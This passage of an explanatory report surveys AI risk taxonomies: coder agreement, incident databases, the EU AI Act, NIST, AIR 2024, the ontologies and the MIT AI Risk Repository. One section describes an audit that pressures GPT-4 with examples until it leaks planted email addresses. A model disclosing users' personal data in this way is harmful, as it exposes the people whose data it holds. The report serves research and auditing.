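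### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each involved a loss of privacy. They agree on 70, which sounds respectable. But if each coder answered "yes" to half the incidents at random, they would both say "yes" to about 25 and both say "no" to about 25, so chance alone would give 50 agreements. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

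The coders reached 20 of the 50 possible agreements beyond those expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how organisations respond to incidents, and two annotators labelled the same 300 records. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a record involved courts or law enforcement, with a kappa of 0.91. They agreed just as often on whether it involved protections against conflicts of interest, but kappa was only 0.17. One annotator used that label three times and the other eight times, and they chose the same record only once. Almost all their agreement was on records where the label plainly did not apply. A taxonomy with 69 harms will have many rare ones, so annotators could match on a high percentage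 of labels and still rarely agree on which records involve those harms.

Krippendorff's alpha, which the AIAAIC group used, can measure agreement among any number of coders. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions from values above 0.80 and only tentative ones from values between 0.67 and 0.80. For ordered scales such as severity, a weighted kappa gives large disagreements more weight than small ones.

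### Where coders disagree

Some later projects did publish their figures. Jiao and colleagues had two coders independently label 150 of their incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two experts classified ten AIID incidents using a severity scale based on CSET's categories. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the paper's authors applied a taxonomy of AI security incidents to five cases.

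| Project | What the coders judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Category of harm | α = 0.73 |
| | Type of failure behind it | α = 0.67 |
| | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | κ = 0.58 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Severity of harm | Weighted κ = 0.31 |
| | Risk level under the EU AI Act | Weighted κ = 0.56 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | All fields of a security incident | 0.65 to 0.78 |

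None of these values exceeds 0.80. The rows can be compared only roughly, because the projects used different statistics and two of the samples were tiny. But in Jiao and colleagues' study, the same coders made all three judgements on the same incidents, and they agreed more about the kind of harm than about its cause or how bad it might have become.

Jiao and colleagues' coders had the most trouble separating improper use from malicious use, and a breach of social norms from a breach of governance rules. The first distinction depends on what the user intended, which a news report may not reveal. The coders also had to choose a single main failure for each incident. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. Jiao and colleagues classified this as a reliability failure, although they also noted that no person had checked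 the alert before the police responded. Another coder could reasonably have chosen the missing check as the main failure.

Differences in expertise also contribute to disagreement between coders. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, the coders disagreed most about harm, which two of the three knew much less about than the third. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between annotators using the CSET taxonomy but could not remove it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task. More training would help with differences in expertise, but it would not settle questions such as whether the bald referee was harmed.

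Lee and colleagues' average of 0.94 shows that incident coding can be much more consistent, at least when the categories are narrower and the coders helped write them.

Language models now do much of this work. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. That figure covers all the labels, including the company that provided the system, which is often easier to establish than who was harmed and how. A smaller Claude model agreed with Opus on the type of risk at 0.88 to 0.90, but two models from one company may make the same mistakes. In the MIT pilot, after the team revised the instructions, an older Claude model matched or exceeded the agreement between the two experts on all five classifications. That standard was low for severity, on which the experts' agreement was only 0.31.

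### What developers and researchers write down

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* collects the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. In July 2024 the platform had 461,181 cards, of which 64,116 (14%) had a section on risk. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the default template in place. Another 1,465 contained nothing of substance, and many of the remaining 9,668 repeated one another. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,863 risks.

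For comparison, they used 967 risks listed by researchers, taken from an earlier version of the AI Risk Repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They sorted the entries from all three sources into the Repository's seven subject categories.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus system failures and limitations | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
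| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

The clearest gap is in malicious use, which accounts for more than a fifth of incidents but only 4% of the risks that developers describe. The gap is plausible because developers who test a model see its errors but not what fraudsters will do with it. One model card for a video model warned only that it "outputs realistic faces", without mentioning scams or fake political speeches.

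The developers' percentages are based on 37,401 mentions, including copies. Someone who adapts a popular model may copy its warnings without thinking about them, so the percentages partly reflect which warnings were attached to popular models. The researchers kept the copies because the other two sources also contain repetition, but copying a file takes much less thought than writing a paper about a risk.

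The catalog's claim that researchers also neglect malicious use and misinformation has weaker support. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the incidents, but people had classified the researchers' risks. In a test on the researchers' list, GPT-4o matched the human labels 83% of the time. Its errors most often put risks from other categories under malicious use (32 risks) or misinformation (26). Similar errors with the incidents could explain part of the gaps of five and seven percentage points.

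The two kinds of list also count different things. A good list of risks may include fraud only once, even if fraud appears a hundred times in a year's news. The percentages therefore cannot show whether a risk is missing from the list. The catalog also describes malicious use and misinformation as the largest share of incidents, which is true only if the two are added together (35%) and compared with every other category individually.

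### Harms that nobody reports

An incident enters a database only after someone notices the harm, links it to software and makes it public. An AIID editor told TIME that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". Language narrows the selection further, since more than 99% of the AIID's reports were in English in March 2023, according to Hoffmann and Frase.

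Maria's case would probably never reach an incident database. She knows that the bank refused her, but she cannot see that her career break caused it or compare herself with other applicants. A leaked file may become news when someone finds it online, but if the bank infers from her work history that she has a child, there may be no sign of it outside the bank. Leaks of sensitive information account for 7% of incidents in the *AI Model Risk Catalog*'s data, but this figure is weak evidence of how often companies make intrusive inferences that nobody discovers.

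Slow harms are also hard to record, because they have no obvious date or single victim. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives counts for 1,498 AIID incidents that the MIT group's tracker had classified. Malicious actors account for 567, privacy and security for 112, and socioeconomic and environmental harms for only 24. According to the website for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the tracker's severity scale rates one incident at a time and does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

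According to the catalog, these counts are low because the harms develop slowly and seldom make the news, so researchers' concern about them is forward-looking. That may be right, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because the counts would be just as low if the harms were rare. Settling the question requires other evidence, such as employment statistics for lost jobs or an audit for hidden inferences.

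Companies' own disclosures do little to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the financial filings that American securities law requires. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies have to disclose what would matter to an investor, and harm spread thinly across society may never cost them money.

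*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats its estimate of the trend in harm as a lower bound. This is reasonable for a single year's total if the recorded cases are genuine, but a rise over time may partly or wholly reflect wider news coverage. If 1,000 people suffer a harm every year and the share of cases that reach the news grows from 10% to 20%, the recorded total doubles while the harm stays the same.

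## Categories used in law, company policy and audits

Miscategorizing an incident in research makes a statistic less accurate, but a bank may break the law if it puts its lending software in the wrong legal category. A company therefore has to be able to apply legal categories before anyone knows whether the software is biased or whom it will harm. The software's purpose is the easiest thing to know at that stage.

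### Levels of risk in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights.

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; manipulative techniques; emotion recognition at work and in education | Nobody may sell or use the system |
| High-risk | Uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, policing and essential services; safety components of products listed in Annex I | Duties before and after the system goes on sale |
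| Transparency duties | Chatbots; software that generates images, audio, video or text | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Other | A spam filter | Few or no specific duties |

The Act treats general-purpose models separately because a model that can write poems and screen job applicants has no single use to classify. Providers of these models have their own duties, and more if their models pose "systemic risk".

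Bias and opacity are not levels in this scheme. They appear mainly as duties on high-risk systems:

- Bias: providers must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination (Article 10).
- Opacity: providers must give organisations that use the system enough information about it (Article 13), and people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions (Article 86).
- Oversight: people must be able to supervise the system while it is in use (Article 14).
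- Accountability: providers must keep technical documentation and run a quality management system (Articles 11 and 17).

Credit scoring of individuals counts as an essential service, so Maria's bank would have all these duties. It would probably have none of them if it used an equally faulty model to decide which customers receive a leaflet. The level depends on how much a mistake could matter, not on what kind of mistake it is.

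The same software can also belong to different risk levels. The Belgian Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *AI Act timeline* explains that emotion recognition is generally prohibited in offices and schools. Elsewhere, the Act lists it as a high-risk use. Under certain conditions, a provider can also decide that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the high-risk list. It must document that assessment and register the system. The provider is therefore the first to classify its own system and has an interest in the result, although the authorities can ask to see its reasoning.

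### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before. The technical standards that providers needed were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise those providers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the parts that had already started.

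| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
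| High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for the products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026 the prohibitions and transparency duties therefore apply, but most of the duties on bias, opacity and oversight do not. The EU postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It did not postpone the right to an explanation, but that right depends on those rules, so Maria probably cannot rely on it for another year.

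Her bank may avoid the high-risk duties for longer. They will apply to a system already in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether refitting the bank's formula to new records each year would count as a significant change.

The amendment also makes it easier to look for bias. Any provider or user of an AI system may now, as an exception, process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data would do. The amendment explicitly creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk level.

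Under the new ban on intimate images, an image generator's legal category can depend on its maker's precautions. The ban covers generators intended to produce such images, and also those that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. A general image generator can therefore leave the prohibited category if its maker adds reasonable safeguards, even if its purpose stays the same.

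The ban also shows that the Act, unlike most AI risk taxonomies, has a procedure for revision. The European Commission must review the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. In its first review, in May 2026, the Commission found no immediate need to change the high-risk list but identified a possible gap for these images, which the amendment closed.

### Characteristics instead of levels

The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, is voluntary. Version 1.0 came out in January 2023, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues still used that version in July 2026. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

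- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

These characteristics are closer to principles than to risks. They apply to every system, so the bank would consider fairness for its leaflets as well as its loans. The framework splits opacity between two characteristics, one that pairs transparency with accountability and another that covers explanation. It also names four activities for an organisation: govern, map, measure and manage.

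Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that the framework explains how to manage risks without specifying which ones, and that its characteristics overlap by design. The overlap matters less here than it would in the AI Act, because no legal duty depends on which characteristic a problem falls under. If two managers disagree about whether Maria's refusal is a failure of validity or of fairness, they can examine both. But the lack of a legal duty also means that Maria could not complain that the bank had breached the framework.

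NIST added a list of 12 risks in July 2024, in a profile for generative AI. They include false statements ("confabulation"), data privacy, harmful bias, environmental impacts, intellectual property and risks from components that other companies supply. The wrong answer that the bank's chatbot gave Maria would count as confabulation. Her rejection by the scoring model would be outside the profile's scope, because that model generates no content.

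### What governments and companies name

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, built a taxonomy of risks from eight government policies (two from the EU, one from the United States and five from China) and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The company policies mostly set out what customers may not do with a model. The researchers read every line by hand, without using language models, and built their categories by grouping the risks they found.

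The taxonomy has four tiers, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. For example, "system and operational risks" includes "operational misuses", which includes "advice in heavily regulated industries", which includes advice on accounting.

| Top-tier category | Specific risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 38 | Malware; automated decisions |
| Content safety | 79 | Harassment; child sexual abuse material |
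| Societal | 52 | Fraud; political manipulation |
| Legal and rights-related | 145 | Privacy violations; discrimination |

The total of 314 risks makes the documents look more detailed than they are. For privacy and discrimination, Zeng and colleagues combined every activity with every protected type of data or personal characteristic, which produced 72 privacy risks and 60 discrimination risks, or 42% of the total. No policy lists all 132 combinations. The method is still useful for testing because each combination can become a test case, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the taxonomy as the basis for a safety benchmark. The 20 protected characteristics include pregnancy and occupation but not caring for a child, so Maria's disadvantage would have to count as discrimination by gender, if it counted at all.

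Harm to workers is the clearest example of a risk that a government named and companies did not. A 2023 order by President Biden warned against using AI to undermine workers' rights, worsen jobs, monitor staff excessively or disrupt the labour force, but none of the company policies covered this. Zeng and colleagues call this a gap, but it exists partly because the company policies are rules for customers. A company can forbid its customers to write malware, but it is unlikely to forbid them to save on labour, since that is one reason they buy the product. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the taxonomy's only source for this category is no longer in force.

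Company policies named more specific dangers, such as models that encourage self-harm, which were often left out of government policies. Together, the company policies covered more categories than the government ones. Zeng and colleagues conclude from this that governments may be able to add requirements without further burdening some companies. That doesn't clearly follow, because a line in a usage policy puts a duty on the customer and requires little of the company, whereas a regulation on the same subject could require the company to test its model and prove the result.

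A list of forbidden uses can also be longer for bad reasons. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had the broadest list, partly because it served customers in China, the EU and the United States. Only DeepSeek and Baidu, another Chinese company, forbade disrupting the social order, a category that includes subverting state authority and otherwise appeared only in Chinese regulations. Zeng and colleagues point out that enforcing some of these rules amounts to censorship.

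As with the lists of principles, a shared broad category can hide differences in what it covers. Every company forbade harassment, which the taxonomy divides into 11 specific risks, but no company named more than six of them. Similarly, the three governments shared broad categories, including automated decisions, privacy violations and discrimination (the paper gives the total as seven but lists ten). Zeng and colleagues argue that only a detailed taxonomy reveals such differences. But this requires coders to distinguish between hundreds of similar risks, and the paper's description of the method includes no measure of coder agreement.

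The documents also date from mid-2024, when only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically forbade non-consensual nudity. The EU has since made it a reason to ban a system.

### From a named risk to a grade

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining how to measure it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider this the field's main weakness. They claim that almost all of the 74 or more existing taxonomies "stop at the catalog", because they name risks without showing how to test for them. Their own taxonomy has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. To define the subcategories, they split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merged two risks if auditors would always test them together.

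They take one risk, the leak of personal data, from its name to a grade:

1. They choose one way in which the leak can happen, the disclosure of data that a user typed in earlier.
2. They define a measurement, the share of trials in which the planted data appear in the output.
3. They set three levels of pressure. The model sees no example of a leak, one example, or three.
4. For email addresses and a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, the leak rates are 0%, 51% and 84%.
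5. They convert each rate to a severity on a scale from 0 to 5, which gives 1, 4 and 5.
6. The worst severity determines the grade, which is E, the lowest. They also label the problem "systemic" because two of the three results reached at least 3.

Reporting the average leak rate, 45%, would hide the most useful finding, that the model's protection holds until someone applies slight pressure. Grading by the worst result avoids this, but it makes the grade depend on how hard the auditor tries, because a fourth, harsher test could lower the grade but never raise it. Even when two auditors use the same name for a risk, their grades are comparable only if they ran similar tests.

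The demonstration is also narrower than the claims made for it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues took the leak rates from a public benchmark published in 2023, so they graded existing results rather than auditing a system in use. They describe the thresholds as a first attempt. They also write that seven outside frameworks "require" control of this risk, but several of these, including AIR 2024 and IBM's AI Risk Atlas, are catalogues that set no requirements.

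All three authors work for Eticas, which they disclose. They judge rival taxonomies by whether these lead to a graded audit, the service their company sells. But a lack of thresholds isn't a flaw in a catalogue meant to help researchers find neglected risks. Their review also omits the 2023 work by Weidinger and colleagues, which collected existing tests for each of its areas of harm. They acknowledge that AIR-Bench turns a taxonomy into tests, though only of models and not of whole systems in the settings where they are used.

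Eticas publishes the 32 subcategories it considers established and one complete example, but keeps most of its tests and thresholds private. A client who received an E for a different risk from the one in the example could read its definition but might not be able to check why a given score counts as severe. This weakens Eticas's claim to provide shared infrastructure, although even one complete example gives critics more to examine than most audit firms do.

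Galdon Clavell and colleagues' test for gaps is more persuasive because it uses someone else's list, the 12 risks in NIST's generative AI profile. The Eticas taxonomy covers seven of them directly and four partly. It does not cover intellectual property, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues say so instead of claiming a weak match.

They also find that the binding laws and standards they reviewed date from before AI agents were widely used or as they emerged. The EU's July 2026 amendment hardly changes this. It adds codes for types of AI system, which determine what an outside assessor is qualified to check, and puts "Agentic AI" under a code for emerging technologies that no other code covers.

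### Risk terms that software can read

A company with many AI systems also has to keep its records consistent as the systems and the law change. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two resources for this. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) defines general concepts, such as "system" and "risk", and the relations between them, such as "has risk". The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 terms that are more specific. Software can search records that use these terms, or check those records against rules.

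AIRO's definitions had to reconcile two views of risk. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The international standard ISO 31073 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be positive and usually concerns the organisation's own aims. Under the ISO definition, Maria's refusal matters because the bank loses a good customer. AIRO limits risk to possible harm and separates a consequence, the direct outcome, from an impact on people, society or the environment. In Maria's case, the consequence is the wrong refusal and the impact is her lost income.

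One of the worked examples is Proctify, an invented program that watches students through a webcam during online exams. It alerts an instructor if a student looks away or another person appears. Part of its record reads as follows:

| Relation | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `airo:isAppliedWithinDomain` | `vair:Education` | The system works in education |
| `airo:hasPurpose` | `vair:DetectingProhibitedBehaviourDuringTest` | It looks for cheating |
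| `airo:hasCapability` | `ex:facial_recognition` | It recognises faces |
| `airo:hasAIUser` | `ex:instructor` | An instructor uses it |
| `airo:hasAISubject` | `vair:Student` | It monitors students |
| `airo:hasRisk` | `ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin` | It may be less accurate for people with darker skin |
| `airo:hasRiskControl` | `ex:bias_testing` | The provider tests for bias |

The first five rows give Proctify's domain, purpose, capability, user and subject, which Golpayegani and colleagues use to decide whether a system is high-risk under Annex III. A program can compare these entries with encoded rules and flag Proctify as probably high-risk. If the EU changes Annex III, someone updates the rules and runs the check again.

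Terms in the record that start with `vair:` belong to the shared vocabulary, while those that start with `ex:` exist only in this example. The purpose is a shared term but the name of the risk is not, so another university's software could match this risk to the same one in its own records only if both records also linked it to a shared term.

VAIR has few terms for harm. It lists 118 purposes and 44 sources of risk but only four consequences and five impacts, whereas the AIAAIC taxonomy has 69 specific harms. This imbalance follows from the law, because a provider needs to know a system's purpose to classify it under Annex III. Golpayegani and colleagues did not aim for a complete list and expect others to add terms for particular sectors.

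Real cases are harder to encode than Proctify. VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, could be classed as high-risk either because it is used in law enforcement or because it helps decide who receives public assistance. Officers can raise its risk score, but in most cases they accepted the score despite warning signs. A record that lists human oversight as a control would be accurate but would make the system seem safer than it is.

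The evidence that the resources work in practice is limited. Golpayegani and colleagues encoded three cases themselves, one of them invented, and did not test whether other people would encode the same system in the same way. They found 121 studies that cited their earlier papers on the two resources, and about a quarter of these citations involved reusing the terms. IBM's researchers have reused AIRO. The definitions may also need revision, because the official standards for the AI Act were unfinished and Golpayegani and colleagues used existing international standards instead.

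## The AI Risk Repository and other attempts to join the taxonomies

A bank that describes its lending software in one vocabulary still has to deal with auditors, regulators and researchers who use others. It would help to merge the taxonomies into a single list, or to record which terms in one correspond to which terms in another. Two projects that classify risks have taken these approaches. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland merged taxonomies to build the AI Risk Repository, while IBM linked terms across taxonomies in its AI Risk Atlas.

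### How 74 documents became two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues searched academic and preprint databases in April 2024, followed citations and asked experts what they had missed. This gave them 17,288 distinct records, too many to read, so they used software that learns from a reviewer's early decisions and moves likely matches to the front of the queue. They planned to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row, provided that four papers they already knew to be essential had turned up. One had not, because the software had placed it several thousand records down. When they switched to a different model, the missing paper appeared within the first two records. The search and the first round of expert advice produced 43 documents, and later recommendations added 31.

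The team copied each risk category from these documents into a database, which now has 1,725 entries. To sort them, they used best-fit framework synthesis, a method that starts from an existing scheme rather than a blank page:

1. Choose the published taxonomy that best suits the purpose.
2. Turn its categories into coding rules and apply them to a sample of the risks.
3. Collect the risks that fit nowhere and look for common themes.
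4. Add, split or redefine categories to make room for them.
5. Repeat with more risks until the categories stop changing.

They did this twice, because some documents list causes and others list kinds of harm, and a single scheme could not hold both. For causes, they started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of the ways an AI system can become dangerous. It classifies dangers by whether they arise before or after deployment, and by whether they arise on purpose, by mistake, from the environment or from the system itself, which gives eight pathways. The coders struggled to decide what counted as the "cause" of a risk, so they coded the "actor" instead. An outside expert objected that guns are not actors, although people use them to kill, so they replaced "actor" with "entity".

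The AI Risk Repository based its subject categories on the six areas of risk that Weidinger and colleagues drew up for language models in 2022. After the first 100 risks were coded, technical failures, attacks on AI systems and races between developers did not fit well anywhere, so the Repository added a seventh domain and several subdomains. After another 100, it reworded categories that suited only software that writes text. After the remaining 577, it separated an AI system's goals from its capabilities, since a system can have the ability to deceive people without having goals of its own.

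Those 777 risks roughly match the first public version of August 2024. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), three later versions more than doubled the collection. The list of subjects has gained only one subdomain since those rounds of coding, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. This stability may mean the list is nearly complete, or it may mean coders who already have 23 categories usually find one that is close enough. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting taxonomy influences how risks are coded.

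### One risk under both taxonomies

The causal taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

- Entity: does it come from a decision or action by a human or by an AI system?
- Intent: is it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- Timing: does it occur before or after deployment?

Each question also allows "Other", for mixed or unclear cases. Coders then use the domain taxonomy to assign the risk to one of seven domains and one of 24 subdomains. They follow the wording of the original document rather than their own view of what happened, so the same problem at Maria's bank can receive different codes if documents describe it differently.

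| | "The model mistakenly refuses carers who would repay" | "By oversight, the bank trains its model on too few carers and so turns them down" |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | Human |
| Intent | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Pre-deployment |
| Domain | Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination and toxicity |
| Subdomain | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |

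This matters for one of the Repository's main findings, that the documents attribute 42% of risks to AI and 38% to humans. These figures describe how people write about risk, not what causes it. For example, the documents attribute 46% of environmental risks to AI systems and 29% to humans, although people decide to build data centres. They attribute 71% of the risks of unfair discrimination to AI, although Slattery and colleagues emphasise in their own description of that subdomain that people design the systems and supply the data.

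Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human-caused risks through training requirements and the AI-caused ones through technical standards. But whether a risk is coded as human-caused or AI-caused can depend on whether a report made "the bank" or "the model" the subject of its sentence, which is a poor basis for choosing a remedy. Maria's bank may need better-trained analysts, a technical standard or both, however its case is coded.

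The timing figures have a similar weakness. Skewed data, for example, usually enter a system before deployment and hurt people afterwards, so the same problem will again be coded differently depending on whether a writer describes the fault or the injury. In the documents, 62% of risks are coded as arising after deployment and only 13% before it, and Slattery and colleagues worry that this may hide dangers in development. Intent is evenly split, with 35% of risks coded as intentional and 35% as unintentional.

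### What the documents cover

The table gives the share of documents that mention each domain and subdomain.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (70%) | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance across groups 16% |
| Privacy and security (67%) | Compromise of privacy 56%; attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them 34% |
| Misinformation (47%) | False or misleading information 37%; loss of a shared reality 16% |
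| Malicious actors and misuse (73%) | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm 60%; disinformation, surveillance and influence 51%; fraud and targeted manipulation 37% |
| Human-computer interaction (52%) | Loss of human agency 34%; overreliance and unsafe use 33% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm (77%) | Inequality and worse jobs 44%; concentration of power 41%; environmental harm 38%; devaluation of human effort 32%; governance failure 27%; competitive dynamics 21% |
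| AI system safety, failures and limitations (78%) | Lack of capability or robustness 56%; goals in conflict with human ones 49%; lack of transparency 30%; dangerous capabilities 26%; multi-agent risks 7%; AI welfare and rights 3% |

The AI Risk Repository has a subdomain for opacity but not for accountability. It puts questions of liability under governance failure, and the difficulty of holding anyone to account for an unexplained decision under lack of transparency.

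No document covers all 24 subdomains. The median is eight, and the range is one to 20. Among the schemes in earlier sections, Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 list covers 15, Hagendorff's review 14, the AIAAIC taxonomy 13, AIR 2024 11, and Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy 10. Low coverage isn't a flaw in a scheme with a narrow purpose, but a company that used such a scheme as its only checklist could miss risks.

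Counting entries gives a different picture from counting documents. Toxic content accounts for 8% of all entries and unfair discrimination for 6%, although almost twice as many documents mention discrimination as toxic content. This can happen because a document that lists ten kinds of offensive output contributes ten entries, while one that treats discrimination as a single risk contributes one. The nine documents added in April 2025 added about 600 categories, compared with about 770 from the original 43. The share of documents is the safer measure, though the documents are not independent either, since three are versions of the taxonomy by Weidinger's group, which also supplied the starting categories.

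Only two documents cover AI welfare, the risk that people might mistreat AI systems capable of experience, and five cover multi-agent risks. Slattery and colleagues recommend that future taxonomies include both. A lack of mentions alone is a weak reason to include a risk, since an author may have considered it and judged it remote. The reason is stronger for multi-agent risks, because many of the documents were written before AI agents began working in teams.

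### When one word names several risks

Psychologists call it a "jingle" fallacy to assume that two things are the same because they share a name, and a "jangle" fallacy to assume that two things differ because their names do. Slattery and colleagues think both are common in writing about AI risk. Their example of a shared name is "privacy", which can mean protection from leaks of training data or from state surveillance.

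The Repository puts leaks under privacy and security, and surveillance under malicious actors. Their causal codes also differ. The documents attribute 60% of the risks in the privacy subdomain to AI and describe 55% as unintentional. For the subdomain that includes surveillance, they attribute 72% to humans and describe 89% as intentional. A developer can reduce leaks by removing personal records from the training data, but that does not limit police surveillance. A company and a civil liberties group that both promise to "address privacy risks" may therefore have no tasks in common.

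The separation is incomplete. The privacy subdomain still combines obtaining, leaking and inferring information, which Solove kept apart because the remedies differ. It also includes the loss of trade secrets, as when Samsung employees revealed confidential material while using ChatGPT for help with code. Because each risk goes in a single category, the Repository's coverage table can fail to show that a taxonomy includes privacy. The AIAAIC taxonomy lists "loss of privacy", but the table does not mark it as covering compromise of privacy. The coders probably filed that entry under surveillance or security. A researcher who used the table to find taxonomies that deal with privacy would miss this one.

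Different names for one risk are easier to handle. IBM uses the term "hallucination" and NIST uses "confabulation", and the Repository can file both under false or misleading information. Without a shared heading, someone comparing only the terms would conclude that each list lacked a risk the other had.

The Repository's own numbering is inconsistent. In the published article, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons, and 4.3 is fraud. The project's main web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses the two numbers. In a dataset, the code "4.2" alone could therefore refer to either subdomain, so anyone who shares codes should include the names.

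### What the Repository leaves out

Slattery and colleagues considered only documents in English, and excluded taxonomies limited to one kind of risk, one industry or one place. Broad lists are easier to merge, but excluding the narrower ones removes much of the most careful work. The 74 documents include none of the specialist classifications of bias, opacity or privacy. They also omit both versions of the Oxford map, perhaps because the researchers searched for "artificial intelligence" together with "risk", "harm" or "hazard", while the map's terms are "algorithms" and "concerns".

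Merging taxonomies can also misrepresent a document's subject. The Repository includes Coghlan and Parker's 2023 framework for harm to animals, but it has no subdomain for animals and records the whole framework under environmental harm. That subdomain describes pollution and energy use, which do not cover a farm animal that suffers because a monitoring system fails.

A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. When a language model later re-sorted the entries for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, some of its mismatches with the original codes were not clearly errors. According to one entry, AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The Repository files this entry under discrimination, while the model put it under misinformation. Because the entry names at least three risks,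 any single category leaves out at least two.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) applies the 24 subdomains to reports by the world's largest companies. Its human coders reached a kappa between 0.43 and 0.72 on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. Choosing among 24 subdomains is harder, so high agreement would be surprising without training.

The Repository also does not record how likely or how serious each risk is. A list that gives equal space to plagiarism and pandemics is of little help to a government deciding where to spend money. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains over three rounds. After each round, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

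The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. They gave dangerous capabilities the highest probability, 21.5%. Competitive dynamics, at 16.6%, was also among the five most severe risks, although only 21% of the Repository's documents mention it. The number of documents that mention a risk is therefore a poor guide to how much it worries experts.

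These ratings partly reflect how the categories are defined. The definition of dangerous capabilities already refers to the potential for "mass harm", so experts unsurprisingly rated it as severe. The category also overlaps with cyberattacks and weapons. As Saeri and colleagues point out, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, so the two probabilities shouldn't be added together. AI welfare was hard to rate because the severity scale had no place for harm to AI systems, and the experts struggled to adapt its human rights column. Saeri and colleagues left the category out of their main severity chart.

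### How IBM links taxonomies

*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the practical problem that a company which has already sorted its AI systems under one taxonomy will not want to redo the work each time a better one appears.

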